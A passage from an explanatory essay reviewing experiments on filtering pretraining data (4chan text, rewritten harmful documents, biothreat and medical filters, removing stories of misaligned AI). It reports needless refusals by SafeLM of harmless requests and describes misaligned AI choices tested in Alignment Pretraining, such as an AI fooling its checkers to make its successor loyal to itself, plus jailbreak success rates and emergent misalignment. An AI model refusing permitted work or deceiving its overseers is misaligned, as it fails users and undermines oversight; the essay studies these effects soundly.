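v(i) is a vector of length one pointing in the feature's direction, so the dot product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. An entanglement of 0 means that the feature is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that it lies on the same line as at least one of them. The formula uses the absolute value because opposite directions are as entangled as identical ones. If a model stored honesty and dishonesty as two ends of one line, as assumed in the argument about inverting heroes, deleting that line to remove dishonesty would also remove honesty.

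Some entanglement is unavoidable. With N features in M dimensions, a result called the Welch bound gives the lowest value that the largest entanglement can have:

√[(N − M) ÷ ((N − 1) × M)]

For three features in a plane, this is √(1 ÷ 4), or 0.5, the cosine of the angle between lines set 60 degrees apart. For 12 features in 4 dimensions, it is √(8 ÷ 44), or about 0.43. The bound doesn't determine how crowded each feature is, since one can have more room if others have less.

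To test whether training data affects which features get more space in a network's internal state, Li and colleagues trained tiny networks with a four-dimensional state on sequences from three sources. Each source cycled through the same four symbols by its own rule, so each network had 12 combinations of source and symbol to represent. The researchers varied how much text one source contributed and trained ten networks at each level. When that source was scarce, its features were more entangled than the others. As its share grew, their entanglement dropped sharply towards the average for the other features, which was around 0.8, well above the theoretical minimum.

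If real models behave like the toy network, a model trained on thoroughly cleaned text has no distinct direction for abuse. It represents the little abuse it has seen in almost the same direction as some more common feature, so steering the model away from abuse also steers it away from that feature. The toy network is far too simple to establish this for language models, so the researchers then trained some.

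### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

Li and colleagues trained a series of models with the design of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They gave every model the same amount of text from a cleaned version of C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abuse, raising the posts' share of the training data from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained two models on each mixture, with different random starting points.

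The more 4chan text a model was trained on, the better it detected toxic statements. Moderate amounts also raised scores on MMLU, an exam-style test of 57 subjects. The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that each use the activity of one attention head, a small component of the network, to tell toxic text from harmless text. On average, the probes were only about one point more accurate on the model with 25% 4chan text than on the model with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18), but the 4chan model had more heads on which the probes did especially well.

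Those heads are the useful ones for steering, a way of controlling a model while it writes. The developer picks a set of heads, 30 in this case, and shifts their activity along the direction that separates toxic text from harmless text. A bigger shift suppresses more abuse but also disturbs the model's other behavior. Li and colleagues measured this disturbance by the model's loss on ordinary web text, which rises as its predictions get worse. They scored toxicity from 0 to 100 using two sets of prompts. Toxigen concerns minority groups, and Real Toxicity Prompts consists of unfinished passages likely to draw out abuse.

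| Steering | Toxigen: clean | Toxigen: 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts: clean | Real Toxicity Prompts: 10% 4chan | Loss: clean | Loss: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

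Without steering, the model trained on 4chan was the more abusive one. Weak steering made it the less abusive one, by a wide margin on Toxigen (16.25 against 36.30), and barely raised either model's loss. Strong steering nearly eliminated the 4chan model's toxicity on Toxigen but raised its loss to 3.23, which is equivalent to choosing among about 25 equally likely next tokens, compared with 14 before steering.

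A fairer comparison uses steering strengths that leave the two models with similar losses. The 4chan model had a loss of 2.85 under medium steering, and the clean model had a loss of 2.88 under strong steering. At these settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on Toxigen (8.19 versus 19.82) but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.28 versus 13.33). Training on abuse therefore has a clear benefit on both tests when steering is light, but only on Toxigen when it is heavier.

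Companies control assistants mostly by further training rather than steering, and Li and colleagues tested that too. After fine-tuning on example conversations, the model pretrained with 10% 4chan text had a toxicity score of 37.62 on Toxigen, slightly below the 39.27 of the clean model, which was pretrained without 4chan text. The gap was much larger after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. The scores were then 27.45 and 38.86. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan text and rose at higher proportions, but it stayed below that of the clean model.

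They also attacked the models with 200 harmful requests, using computer-generated text designed to make a model comply. Under strong steering, 38.5% of the attacks succeeded against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one. With 200 requests, the 7.5-point difference has a standard error of about 5 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

In this experiment, the models trained on more abuse also had more training overall. The researchers kept the clean text constant and added 4chan posts, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. This meant that abuse could not do harm by displacing good text, but it makes the benefit harder to attribute to the abuse itself. Forum posts contain slang and quarrels as well as slurs, and some of the benefit may come from that variety. The extra quantity probably doesn't explain all of the benefit, since the best results came at 10% rather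 than 25%, and the added posts did not improve the models' predictions of ordinary web text. Adding the same number of polite forum posts would be a better test.

Li and colleagues give good evidence against the assumption that a model trained on less toxic text is always easier to make safe. Their claim to have definitively answered whether developers should filter toxic data is too strong, because they tested small models trained on abuse from one forum.

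### Rewriting harmful text

A developer can also keep the information in a harmful document but present it differently. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did this in *Safety Pretraining* to train SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They used classifiers to score web documents for harm from 0 to 5. A language model then rewrote documents with scores of 1 to 3 as lessons, podcasts or conversations that explain why the material is sensitive. They turned the worst documents into dialogues in which someone asks for help with something harmful, such as fraud, and receives a polite refusal with reasons. They also had a model rework those dialogues as short educational articles, which they call moral education.

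One of their examples shows what rewriting can lose. The original page describes a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, and mentions that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The rewritten version opens with a child asking about a picture of people hanging from trees, and a parent answers that racism led some people to do very hurtful things. These opening lines are kind and accurate, but they omit the city, the year and the souvenirs. A psychology student would most need to know about the souvenirs, because they show that ordinary people could regard a murder as entertainment. A con man's script rewritten the same way might explain why it is wrong to trick old people but not how he does it.

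Maini and colleagues tested the parts of their method one at a time. They gave all the models the same kind of post-training, including practice at refusing, and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, because even harmless fine-tuning tends to weaken refusals. The model trained on raw web text then complied with 38.8% of harmful requests. A model trained only on documents with a harm score of zero, which is plain filtering, complied with 43.8%. Adding the rewritten documents lowered the rate to 33.6%, adding refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding moral education lowered it to 20.0%.

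The largest remaining drop came from labelling. During pretraining, the researchers scattered a special marker through harmful passages. When the finished model wrote an answer, a search procedure repeatedly discarded the half of its candidate continuations most likely to lead to the marker. The compliance rate fell to about 8%, compared with about 30% when they introduced the marker only in post-training. A model can apparently make good use of harmful text if something in the text identifies it as harmful.

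Maini and colleagues conclude from the 43.8% figure that a model never trained on unsafe material does not learn how to respond to it. That is plausible, but the model was also trained on a narrower range of text, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. The result is compatible with Longpre and colleagues' finding that filtered models produce less toxic text, because they tested how models continued prompts directly after pretraining, while Maini and colleagues tested whether later refusal training would last. Whether that training withstands deliberate attempts to undo it is a separate question.

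A high compliance rate also doesn't show that the filtered model was good at harmful tasks, since a feeble scam and a convincing one both count as compliance.

On nine standard benchmarks, SafeLM did about as well as the model trained on raw text. The benchmarks cover science, arithmetic, general facts and common sense, but none involves writing a character or explaining a deception. The evidence on needless refusals is mixed. Maini and colleagues found no increase on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful, though they also acknowledge a modest effect on helpfulness. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that SafeLM refused to write about a trip to Japan in the style of Shakespeare because the style was not appropriate, and refused to design an advertisement for nappies because it would not help with children's products. Two examples chosen by a competitor don't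 establish a rate, but tests of factual knowledge would not detect refusals like these.

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) also supports adding helpful text, and it avoids the problem of unequal quantities. The last 500 million tokens of pretraining were either ordinary web text or text about safety, and both models then had the same post-training. On XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts, the score for how far refusals later eroded was 51.2 after web text and 35.7 after safety text. Both models had the same amount of final training, so the content must have made the difference. Repeating the safety text did not cause the improvement, because a single pass through that corpus, which had only 219 million tokens, gave 35.3. As with SafeLM, though, the experiment measured refusal, and a model can refuse well without understanding the people making the requests.

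### What a large developer discloses

Larger models go through similar filters, but their developers seldom publish what the models lost as a result. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is unusually detailed. Beam is an open-weight model, which anyone can download. It has 501 billion parameters and was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Reflection removed duplicated text, "not safe for work" content and sensitive personal information, and it plans to add detection of individual harms. The report describes no filter aimed specifically at fraud or manipulation.

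Reflection found that a standard set of rules for removing low-quality web pages would have discarded 80 to 88% of the tokens in its science, code and mathematics collections, so it filtered those subjects separately. Its account of safety filtering gives no comparable figure for fiction. If the novels in the Pile are typical, a filter for explicit content probably removes many novels. Reflection also tested changes to its training recipe on smaller models, judging the changes largely by how well the models predicted web pages and code. Those tests would probably not reveal that a model had become worse at writing a bully or a seducer.

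Most of Beam's visible caution comes from post-training. In the company's own tests, it refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Its failure to comply with the other 18.5% of harmless requests may have nothing to do with filtering the pretraining text.

Beam was pretrained on about a thousand times as many tokens as the models that Li and colleagues trained, and nobody appears to have repeated the 4chan experiment at anything near that scale. A larger model has more dimensions in which to keep features apart, so a rare feature might overlap less with others. But a larger model also learns more features, which could cancel the advantage. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) fine-tunes existing models of up to 7 billion parameters on a cleaned-up collection of hate speech. Those models had already learned about abuse in pretraining, so the experiment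 can't show what happens to a model that never did.

### Villains with good manners

Deceivers often speak politely. A con man has no reason to swear at the widow he is cheating, an impostor posing as a finance director writes a courteous email, and a manipulative husband may sound more considerate than an honest one. Perspective API would give most of their speech a low toxicity score, so the filters in these experiments probably left most deceivers in the training text. The recognition tests included no questions about deceivers.

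Toxicity is also easier than deception for a model to learn from text alone. Although some abuse is subtle, a slur is usually recognisable from the sentence that contains it, whereas a lie often isn't. Li and colleagues found that more examples of abuse gave a model a more distinct representation of abuse. More examples of manipulation might have a similar effect, but only if the model can identify them as manipulation. The researchers mention that excluding data could have unintended consequences for role-play, and leave this for future work.

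The loss from removal may also differ. A long fraud takes much more technique than abuse, so a small loss from removing slurs is only weak evidence that removing text about swindlers would also do little harm.

Iago in *Othello* is both abusive and deceptive. In the opening scene he shouts obscene racial insults about Othello to Desdemona's father, and a token-level filter would probably cut those lines. When he later lies to Othello about the handkerchief, he is respectful and seems reluctant to speak, so the filter would leave the whole speech in.

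## Training without hazardous science

A swindler needs knowledge, such as how a bank checks a large transfer or which excuse will stop a widow from ringing her daughter. Toxicity filters remove a manner of speaking that he can do without, so experiments that filter out a body of knowledge are a closer comparison. Researchers have run such experiments on weapons-related biology and on medicine, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects.

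### A blocklist of 6,178 terms

In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion tokens came from about 410 million web documents. The last 50 billion were half web text and half academic papers, encyclopedia articles and worked questions. They wanted a model that knew little about biological weapons but was otherwise normal.

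The full filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms. To make the list, the researchers used a language model to pick out the technical terms in 15,231 scientific papers on subjects related to biological threats. They kept a term only if those papers accounted for at least 40% of its appearances in their labelled collection. A document that contains two or more of the listed terms goes on to the second stage, a classifier that estimates how likely the document is to be hazardous.

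The "strong" version skips the classifier and discards everything the blocklist catches, which was 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the documents in the final stretch of training. The "weak" version filters the web documents the same way but uses the classifier in the final stretch, where it discarded 4.96% of the documents and replaced them with ones that the blocklist had caught and the classifier had cleared. Filtered models trained on a little of their remaining text more than once, so every model trained on the same number of tokens. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added less than 1% to the total computation.

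The blocklist catches a lot of harmless text. Its terms include "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "inactivated vaccine", so a page of advice for expectant parents could easily contain two of them. Applying both stages to the web documents, with the classifier's cut-off at 0.5, removed only 0.94% of them. By that standard, roughly eight of every nine web documents that the strong filter discarded were probably harmless.

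A blocklist can work here because hazardous science has its own vocabulary. Few people write "sarbecovirus" unless they are writing about viruses. Con men and honest people both say "urgent", "trust me" and "keep this between us", so hardly any of a con man's words would pass the 40% test. A filter for his speech would have to rely almost entirely on the classifier.

### What the filtered models lost and kept

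The researchers measured the intended loss with WMDP-Bio, part of a benchmark called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Its 1,273 multiple-choice questions cover facts that are related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest option scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. They also used a version that never shows the model the options together. It measures the probability the model assigns to each answer after the question and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice.

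MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading measured whether the models kept their other abilities. PIQA has questions about physical tasks around the house, HellaSwag requires choosing the continuation of an everyday scene that makes sense, and LAMBADA requires predicting the last word of a passage from a novel.

| Test (% correct) | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
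| WMDP-Bio, options shown, 868 questions | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP-Bio, options not shown, 1,076 questions | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| HellaSwag | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |
| LAMBADA | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |

Both filtered models scored close to chance on hazardous biology when the answer options were hidden. The filter had only a modest amount of knowledge to remove, because the researchers stopped training the unfiltered model soon after it passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test.

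The strong filter lowered the model's MMLU score by 1.7 points. Four of the 57 subjects are biology, virology or medical genetics. If each subject counted equally, scores in those four would have had to fall by about 24 points to account for the whole loss, and a model that had average scores in them would then be close to guessing. Some of the loss probably came from other subjects, such as anatomy and clinical medicine, or from chance differences between training runs. The weak filter lowered the score by only 0.1 points, which suggests that restoring harmless biology late in training can recover most of the loss.

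Of the knowledge a developer wants to keep, harmless biology is most at risk, much as explanations of fraud would be if the developer removed con men. *Deep Ignorance* tests harmless biology separately with school and college questions but presents the results only as a chart. Its claim of no apparent net loss covers abilities outside biology.

The tests reveal even less about fiction or social reasoning. Only HellaSwag and LAMBADA come near either, and neither tests whether a model can tell what a character believes or why he is lying. LAMBADA scores are also unstable. Elsewhere in the paper, the unfiltered model's score rises from 51.9 to 61.6 after extra practice at multiple-choice questions. The weakly filtered model scores 61.7 after the same practice, so its seven-point lead in the table doesn't show that filtering out virology made it better at reading novels. The researchers warn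 that discarding so much text may change a model in ways that standard benchmarks miss.

The researchers also tried adding false knowledge. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with wrong facts, then mixed the results into the final part of training, expecting the filtered models to know even less. Instead, the false papers often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. Similarly, replacing competent con men with clumsy ones in the training text would still show a model what a con man's approach looks like.

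### Removing tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford wanted a finer filter. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, trying to remove medicine while keeping biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous abilities, which models of that size are too weak to show.

To label individual tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. They picked out 600 features that respond to medical content and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. The label could then spread to neighbouring tokens, so that the filter would catch the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". They used these labels to train a classifier that needs much less computation. It reads the words on both sides of a token, because "virus" may appear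 on a page about influenza or a page about computers.

They then compared two ways of using the labels. With masking, the model still receives the medical tokens as input but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never receives it. Masking keeps the text coherent, but the model may still form some representation of the medical content. Removal prevents this but leaves many gaps in the text.

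The difference between masking text and removing it could matter a good deal for villains, although nobody seems to have tested this. If a developer masked Iago's speeches, the model would still read his lies while learning to predict Othello's replies, so it would practice understanding a victim without practicing the deceiver's lines. If the developer replaced the speeches with placeholders, the model would learn to predict Othello's replies without seeing the lies he was answering.

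Filtering by token preserves more of the knowledge related to medicine because medical text is scattered across the web. A document filter flagged 18% of the pages as medical, but only half of the tokens on those pages were medical, so dropping the pages also discarded the non-medical half. Only about 23% of all pages contained no medical tokens, so a document filter must either discard many mostly non-medical pages or let their medical passages through. Rathi and Radford varied the strictness of both filters on models with 521 million parameters. The token filter harmed the prediction of biology papers less than the document filter did when both harmed the prediction of medical papers equally.

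A model can learn a surprising amount from stray passages. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from the occasional French sentences quoted in its English training pages. A model might learn about con men in the same way, from newspaper reports that quote them for a line or two.

### The size of the loss in medicine

Rathi and Radford express the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown. They measure how well a filtered model predicts medical text, then estimate how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict it equally well:

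slowdown = computing used by the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model needs for the same result

At 1.8 billion parameters, token removal gave a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, and document filtering gave about 30-fold. If the token-filtered model took 7,000 hours to train, an unfiltered one would be as good at medical text after an hour. The larger figure is an extrapolation. According to the paper, the models spanned two orders of magnitude in training compute, so a ratio of 7,000 requires extending the trend line well below the smallest model. The measure also favours token filtering, which works directly on what the model learns to predict. But both slowdowns grew with model size, which is evidence against the idea that a larger model would fill in what was removed, at least up to this size.

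In tests that don't depend on prediction, the filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. On MMLU, token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and left scores in other sciences and the humanities unchanged. The lower biology scores are compatible with the claim that token filtering spares more biology, because the token-filtered model had lost far more medicine than the document-filtered one.

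The models' written answers show how their missing knowledge would affect users. When asked how adults usually get botulism, a form of food poisoning, the model trained with masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with removal described a cold as a lack of heat, usually below 10°C. It also recommended regular lung cleaning to protect against lung cancer. The document-filtered model stayed closer to the subject, advising people to avoid raw meat and eggs because of botulism.

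None of these answers indicates that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Each is based on a neighbouring subject that the model did learn, and all are equally confident in tone. A model trained without con men might fail the worried son in the same way. Told that a man rings his mother every evening about her savings, it might offer sensible advice on loneliness or household budgets and never mention fraud. A refusal would at least have led him to look for help elsewhere. The models that gave these answers are small, and a better one might indicate when it can't answer reliably.

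The experiment can't show what filtering does to a model's knowledge of people. Rathi and Radford did not count psychology, psychiatry or mental illness as medical, so those subjects stayed in the training text.

### Telling medicine apart from other text, and from itself

A developer who removes a subject from the training data may still want the model to recognise it, if only to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested whether filtered models can do this by training probes on the models' internal states to separate medical tokens from others. The probes worked almost as well on filtered models as on unfiltered ones, and the gap closed as the models grew.

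They then tested a finer distinction, between neurology papers and infectious disease papers. The token-filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model, but the document-filtered model did not. They ran this test only on their smallest models, which had 61 million parameters, and a bigger model might have done better.

Their explanation is that a filtered model can tell text like its training data from text unlike it. Medical tokens are all unfamiliar, so the model can separate them from everything else without knowing what they mean, but it would need some medical knowledge to tell a stroke from a fever.

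By analogy, a model trained without villains might detect that a scene is sinister but not whether the visitor is flattering his host or blackmailing him, though this is only an inference. A vague warning that something is wrong with the finance director's email could be enough for the office worker. The worried son needs more, because advice for someone being threatened differs from advice for someone being charmed.

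Even the analogy may be too optimistic. Blackmail can consist entirely of ordinary words that a model would have seen in other settings, as in "I'd hate your wife to hear about this". Rathi and Radford suggest that models trained on less toxic text become worse at spotting toxicity because they have seen the words but not their hostile use. If villainy resembles toxicity in this respect, filtering could weaken a model's broad recognition of villainy as well as its ability to make fine distinctions.

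They also trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions and answer general ones. The model trained with token removal learned this best, refusing new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more general ones. The document-filtered model refused general questions almost as often as medical ones.

That last result depends on how the model refuses. In a second version of the test, the models learned to produce a single special token instead of a written refusal, and the document-filtered model then refused few general questions. So document filtering doesn't always make a model worse at telling forbidden subjects from permitted ones. But the written version is closer to how assistants behave, so a developer who discarded whole novels and court reports would have reason to check whether the model now refuses requests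 for ordinary love stories.

### Filtering at the large developers

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic. The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch on the same number of examples. For one model in each pair, a classifier had removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training text. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. The researchers call this a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance and the filtered model scored 2.9 points lower. They found no significant drop in general knowledge, code or the prediction of prose.

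The drop was small partly because the unfiltered model knew little to begin with. Chen and colleagues report that over-aggressive filtering mainly damaged harmless chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the target. If the same pattern holds for con men, filtering too strictly would put at risk the abilities that the novelist and the psychology student want, and algebra scores would not reveal the damage.

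Choosing the classifier was also difficult. One candidate, a large model given written instructions about what counts as harmful, did best on test documents written by two versions of the same model. But when Chen and colleagues added it to the pipeline as a second check on real web pages, the resulting model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained without any filtering. They suggest that harm is too subtle to define in a short instruction. Manipulation is surely harder to define than nerve gas, since the same compliment can be kind or predatory depending on what the speaker wants.

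Rathi and Radford tested the effect of such errors by flipping some of their classifier's labels at random. Even a few extra mistakes made filtering much less effective. A stricter cut-off can make up for a poor classifier, but it also worsens the model's performance on everything else. A developer whose classifier often mistakes flirting for grooming would therefore have to either leave many villains in the training data or remove many lovers as well.

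In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, says that public research of this kind is rare because it is slow and expensive. The computing contract for her team's training runs cost $476,000. Large companies could afford many such experiments, but she describes them as "incredibly secretive". OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biological knowledge out of the training text for an open-weight model. *Deep Ignorance* observes that developers who mention such filtering don't give precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result.

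### Knowledge and propensities

These results seem to conflict with the experiments on toxic text. Models trained without hazardous biology still lacked that knowledge after attacks that undo most other safeguards. But when Maini and colleagues removed toxic or harmful text, their model was more likely to comply with harmful requests after safety training. Li and colleagues found that including some abusive text in the training data made a model easier to control. Both teams proposed that a model has to understand bad behaviour to avoid it.

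*Deep Ignorance* offers a conjecture that would reconcile the two sets of findings. A filter can remove knowledge, in the sense of scientific or engineering facts, because it is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents. Propensities, such as being rude or going along with a harmful request, need no precise information, so a model can acquire them from almost anything. Deleting the worst examples mostly deprives the model of practice at recognising such behaviour. On this view, the idea that a model must understand bad behaviour applies only to propensities.

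The researchers tried part of this on two models from Maini and colleagues, one trained on filtered text and one not. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, and it was much easier to corrupt with a prompt full of examples of compliance. These results fit the conjecture, but the models had only 1.7 billion parameters, and the grading combined whether a model attempted the harmful task with how well it did it, which also depends on what the model knows.

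Rathi and Radford's account of familiar and unfamiliar tokens explains much of the same evidence differently. Biology and medicine have distinctive vocabularies and toxicity mostly doesn't, so a filter might succeed because the forbidden text looks different, regardless of what ability it teaches. The conjecture also combines two properties, precision and rarity, that don't always occur together. The fact that aspirin thins the blood is precise but not rare, since thousands of ordinary pages mention it.

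Fraud would make a good test because it includes precise knowledge in plain words. A researcher could invent a fraud with several specific steps, describe it in everyday language and add the description to a few hundred documents. The researcher could also add many thousands of conversations in which people tell small, unskilled lies, and train four models, one with both additions, one with only the fraud, one with only the lies and one with neither. If the conjecture is right, the models without the fraud documents should be unable to reconstruct the scheme, while the models without the lying conversations should lie about as readily as the others. If the effect depends on vocabulary, removing the fraud documents should work much less well than removing virology did. Varying the number of documents that describe the fraud would separate the effect of rarity from that of precision.

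The conjecture is discouraging for anyone who hopes to make models safer by removing villains from their training data. The worry about Claude Opus 4's paperclips concerned a propensity. If filters remove only knowledge, the model would lose its knowledge of con men's techniques, which novelists and fraud investigators need, but keep whatever inclination to deceive it would otherwise have had. It would still be somewhat safer, since an unskilled liar does less harm than a skilled one.

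Other researchers expect more from filtering. Rathi and Radford think their results probably extend to character traits and to stories about misaligned AI, though they tested neither. Chen and colleagues propose removing papers that describe how an AI could scheme, deceive or sabotage, and documents that encourage it to do so. They suggest that a model trained without this text might be both less able and less inclined to behave this way. The conjecture in *Deep Ignorance* implies that the model would lose the capability but keep the inclination.

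## Training without stories of misaligned machines

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) filtered out nearly all text about AI, including stories of murderous computers, and measured how the resulting model behaved. This removal was broader than the one Chen and colleagues proposed, and appears to be the closest anyone has come to removing a whole class of villain from a training corpus.

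A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its developers did not want it to have. Science fiction has many, such as HAL 9000, the ship's computer that kills most of the crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and researchers write essays and papers warning about real ones. A base model learns from this text how AIs tend to act, just as it learns how con men tend to act, but developers later tell the finished model that it is an AI. If it then predicts its own actions from what it has read about AIs, the stories and warnings could help make it misaligned, an effect researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment.

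### A filter for evil computers

The filter removed any page containing one of 221 names and phrases, such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "RLHF". It also removed any page that contained both a word for a non-human mind, such as "robot", and a word with bad associations, such as "kills", "deceives" or "manipulates", even if the two words were far apart.

Tice and colleagues designed the list to catch all 230 of their sample documents about non-human minds in conflict with people, and they accepted many false alarms to do so. The list flagged 9.30% of the main pretraining text. One flagged document reports a public meeting about the ethics of military AI. Another is a podcast transcript that mostly advertises a course on making friends at work. The list would also flag an article about a factory robot that manipulates car parts.

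Human villains stayed in the corpus, so a filtered model could still learn from pages about Iago or con men, unless those pages also mentioned a robot.

### Four models and their choices

The main experiment compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text, then on about 50 billion tokens of mostly better text in a final stage called midtraining. The unfiltered model began as the baseline model from *Deep Ignorance*. The filtered model's training data repeated some of the remaining pages to replace those removed. The last two models trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% invented documents, written by other language models, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. The AI behaves badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The documents include news articles, lecture transcripts, science fiction and film plots.

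Tice and colleagues tested the models by telling each one that it was an AI and giving it 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can either make it loyal to the developers' goals or make it loyal to the AI's own goals and fool the people who check it. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from essays, blog posts and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 from a textbook. The invented documents describe situations like those in the first group, but none match the textbook questions, so the textbook questions test whether an effect extends beyond the situations in the training text.

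The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, before and after post-training.

| Training text | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Post-trained, article questions | Post-trained, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Unfiltered, with extra misaligned stories | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
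| Unfiltered, with extra aligned stories | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

Among the base models, filtering lowered the rate by 14 points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions. Adding stories about misaligned machines raised it by 6 points on the situations the stories covered, but did not raise it on the others. Adding stories about aligned machines had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the textbook questions.

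The unfiltered base model's 45% is slightly below the 50% that random choice between two options would give, so the model showed a slight preference for behaving well. It also had the strongest bias of any of the models towards choosing an option by its position. Tice and colleagues asked every question with the options in both orders, so this bias favoured neither action but pulled the score towards 50%. If a model picked the first option regardless of content on a fifth of the questions, and otherwise chose as the filtered model did, it would score about 35% instead of 31%, so a bias of that size explains only part of the gap between 31% and 45%.

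Each mixture also had only one training run. The paper's margins of error, about one or two points, cover changes in the wording of the questions but not chance differences between runs.

Even so, the results count against a strict version of the conjecture in *Deep Ignorance*, because removing text changed a propensity. Kyle O'Brien worked on both papers, which used similar models. The results may differ from the conjecture because the questions concern what an AI would do, and the filter removed most of the training text on that subject. Removing most of the text about rudeness would be much harder.

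The test reveals little about whether the filtered model could still play a misaligned AI. Tice and colleagues checked their questions on GPT-5.2, a much more capable model from OpenAI. It chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A model can therefore know what a misaligned AI would do and still rarely do it. Nobody appears to have given the filtered model that last instruction. Doing so would show whether it had lost the knowledge or only the tendency to act on it.

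### A surprise after post-training

All four models then received the same post-training, about two million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The model trained on extra misaligned stories had been the worst on the article questions, but after post-training it did better than both the unfiltered and the filtered models. The gap was wider when the prompt described the model as helpful, honest and harmless, with 21% for this model and 34% for the unfiltered one (lower is better).

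Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing plenty of bad behaviour early on may make a model easier to train out of it, as Li and colleagues proposed for abusive text. The invented documents would fit this explanation because they describe the bad choice and give the AI's reasons for avoiding the good one, so the model could easily distinguish the two.

This remains a guess, because Tice and colleagues did not check whether the model represented misalignment more distinctly. They also trained models with the misaligned stories added only near the end of pretraining. Those models chose the misaligned action 67% to 73% of the time before post-training and about 45% afterwards, which is worse than the unfiltered model. Perhaps the stories have to come early, but these models were also trained on only about a tenth as many, so either the timing or the quantity could be responsible. In the run that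 produced the surprise, the misalignment rate fell sharply at the start of midtraining, although the share of misaligned stories had not changed. Tice and colleagues could not explain the drop.

An earlier version of *Alignment Pretraining*, posted in December 2025, found the opposite: after post-training, the model given extra stories of misaligned machines was still worse than the unfiltered one, at 60% against 46%. It had seen those stories only during midtraining, so this agrees with the later finding about stories seen late in training. The surprising result therefore rests on a single model, and it would be rash to conclude that developers should add such stories.

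Post-training also shrank the benefit of filtering. On the article questions, the filtered model's lead fell from 14 points to 4, or to 10 when the prompt began by telling the models that they were AI assistants.

Filtering did not prevent the broad misalignment seen in models trained to write insecure code. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, and every model became broadly misaligned. After training on the bad medical advice, the filtered model produced the claim that men should make most of society's decisions. Its original training data still included many unpleasant people, though very little about evil machines. If fine-tuning on harmful advice causes misalignment by strengthening malicious characters the model has already learned, the human ones may have been enough.

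### The filtered model's losses

The paper's summary gives a loss in general ability of at most four percentage points, but that figure is for models trained with added stories of aligned machines. The filtered model lost less. After post-training, it averaged 48% on seven benchmarks, compared with 49% for the unfiltered model. The two models scored the same on MMLU and school mathematics, and the filtered model was one or two points lower on science questions, household tasks, following instructions and recalling facts. Its largest loss was on a spelling test, where it scored 28% against 33%. That test accounts for half of the total difference, but there is no obvious reason why removing stories about machines would hurt spelling, so chance is a likely cause.

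None of the seven tests involves following a story or working out what a character believes. The average could also hide a loss in the subjects closest to the target, such as robotics.

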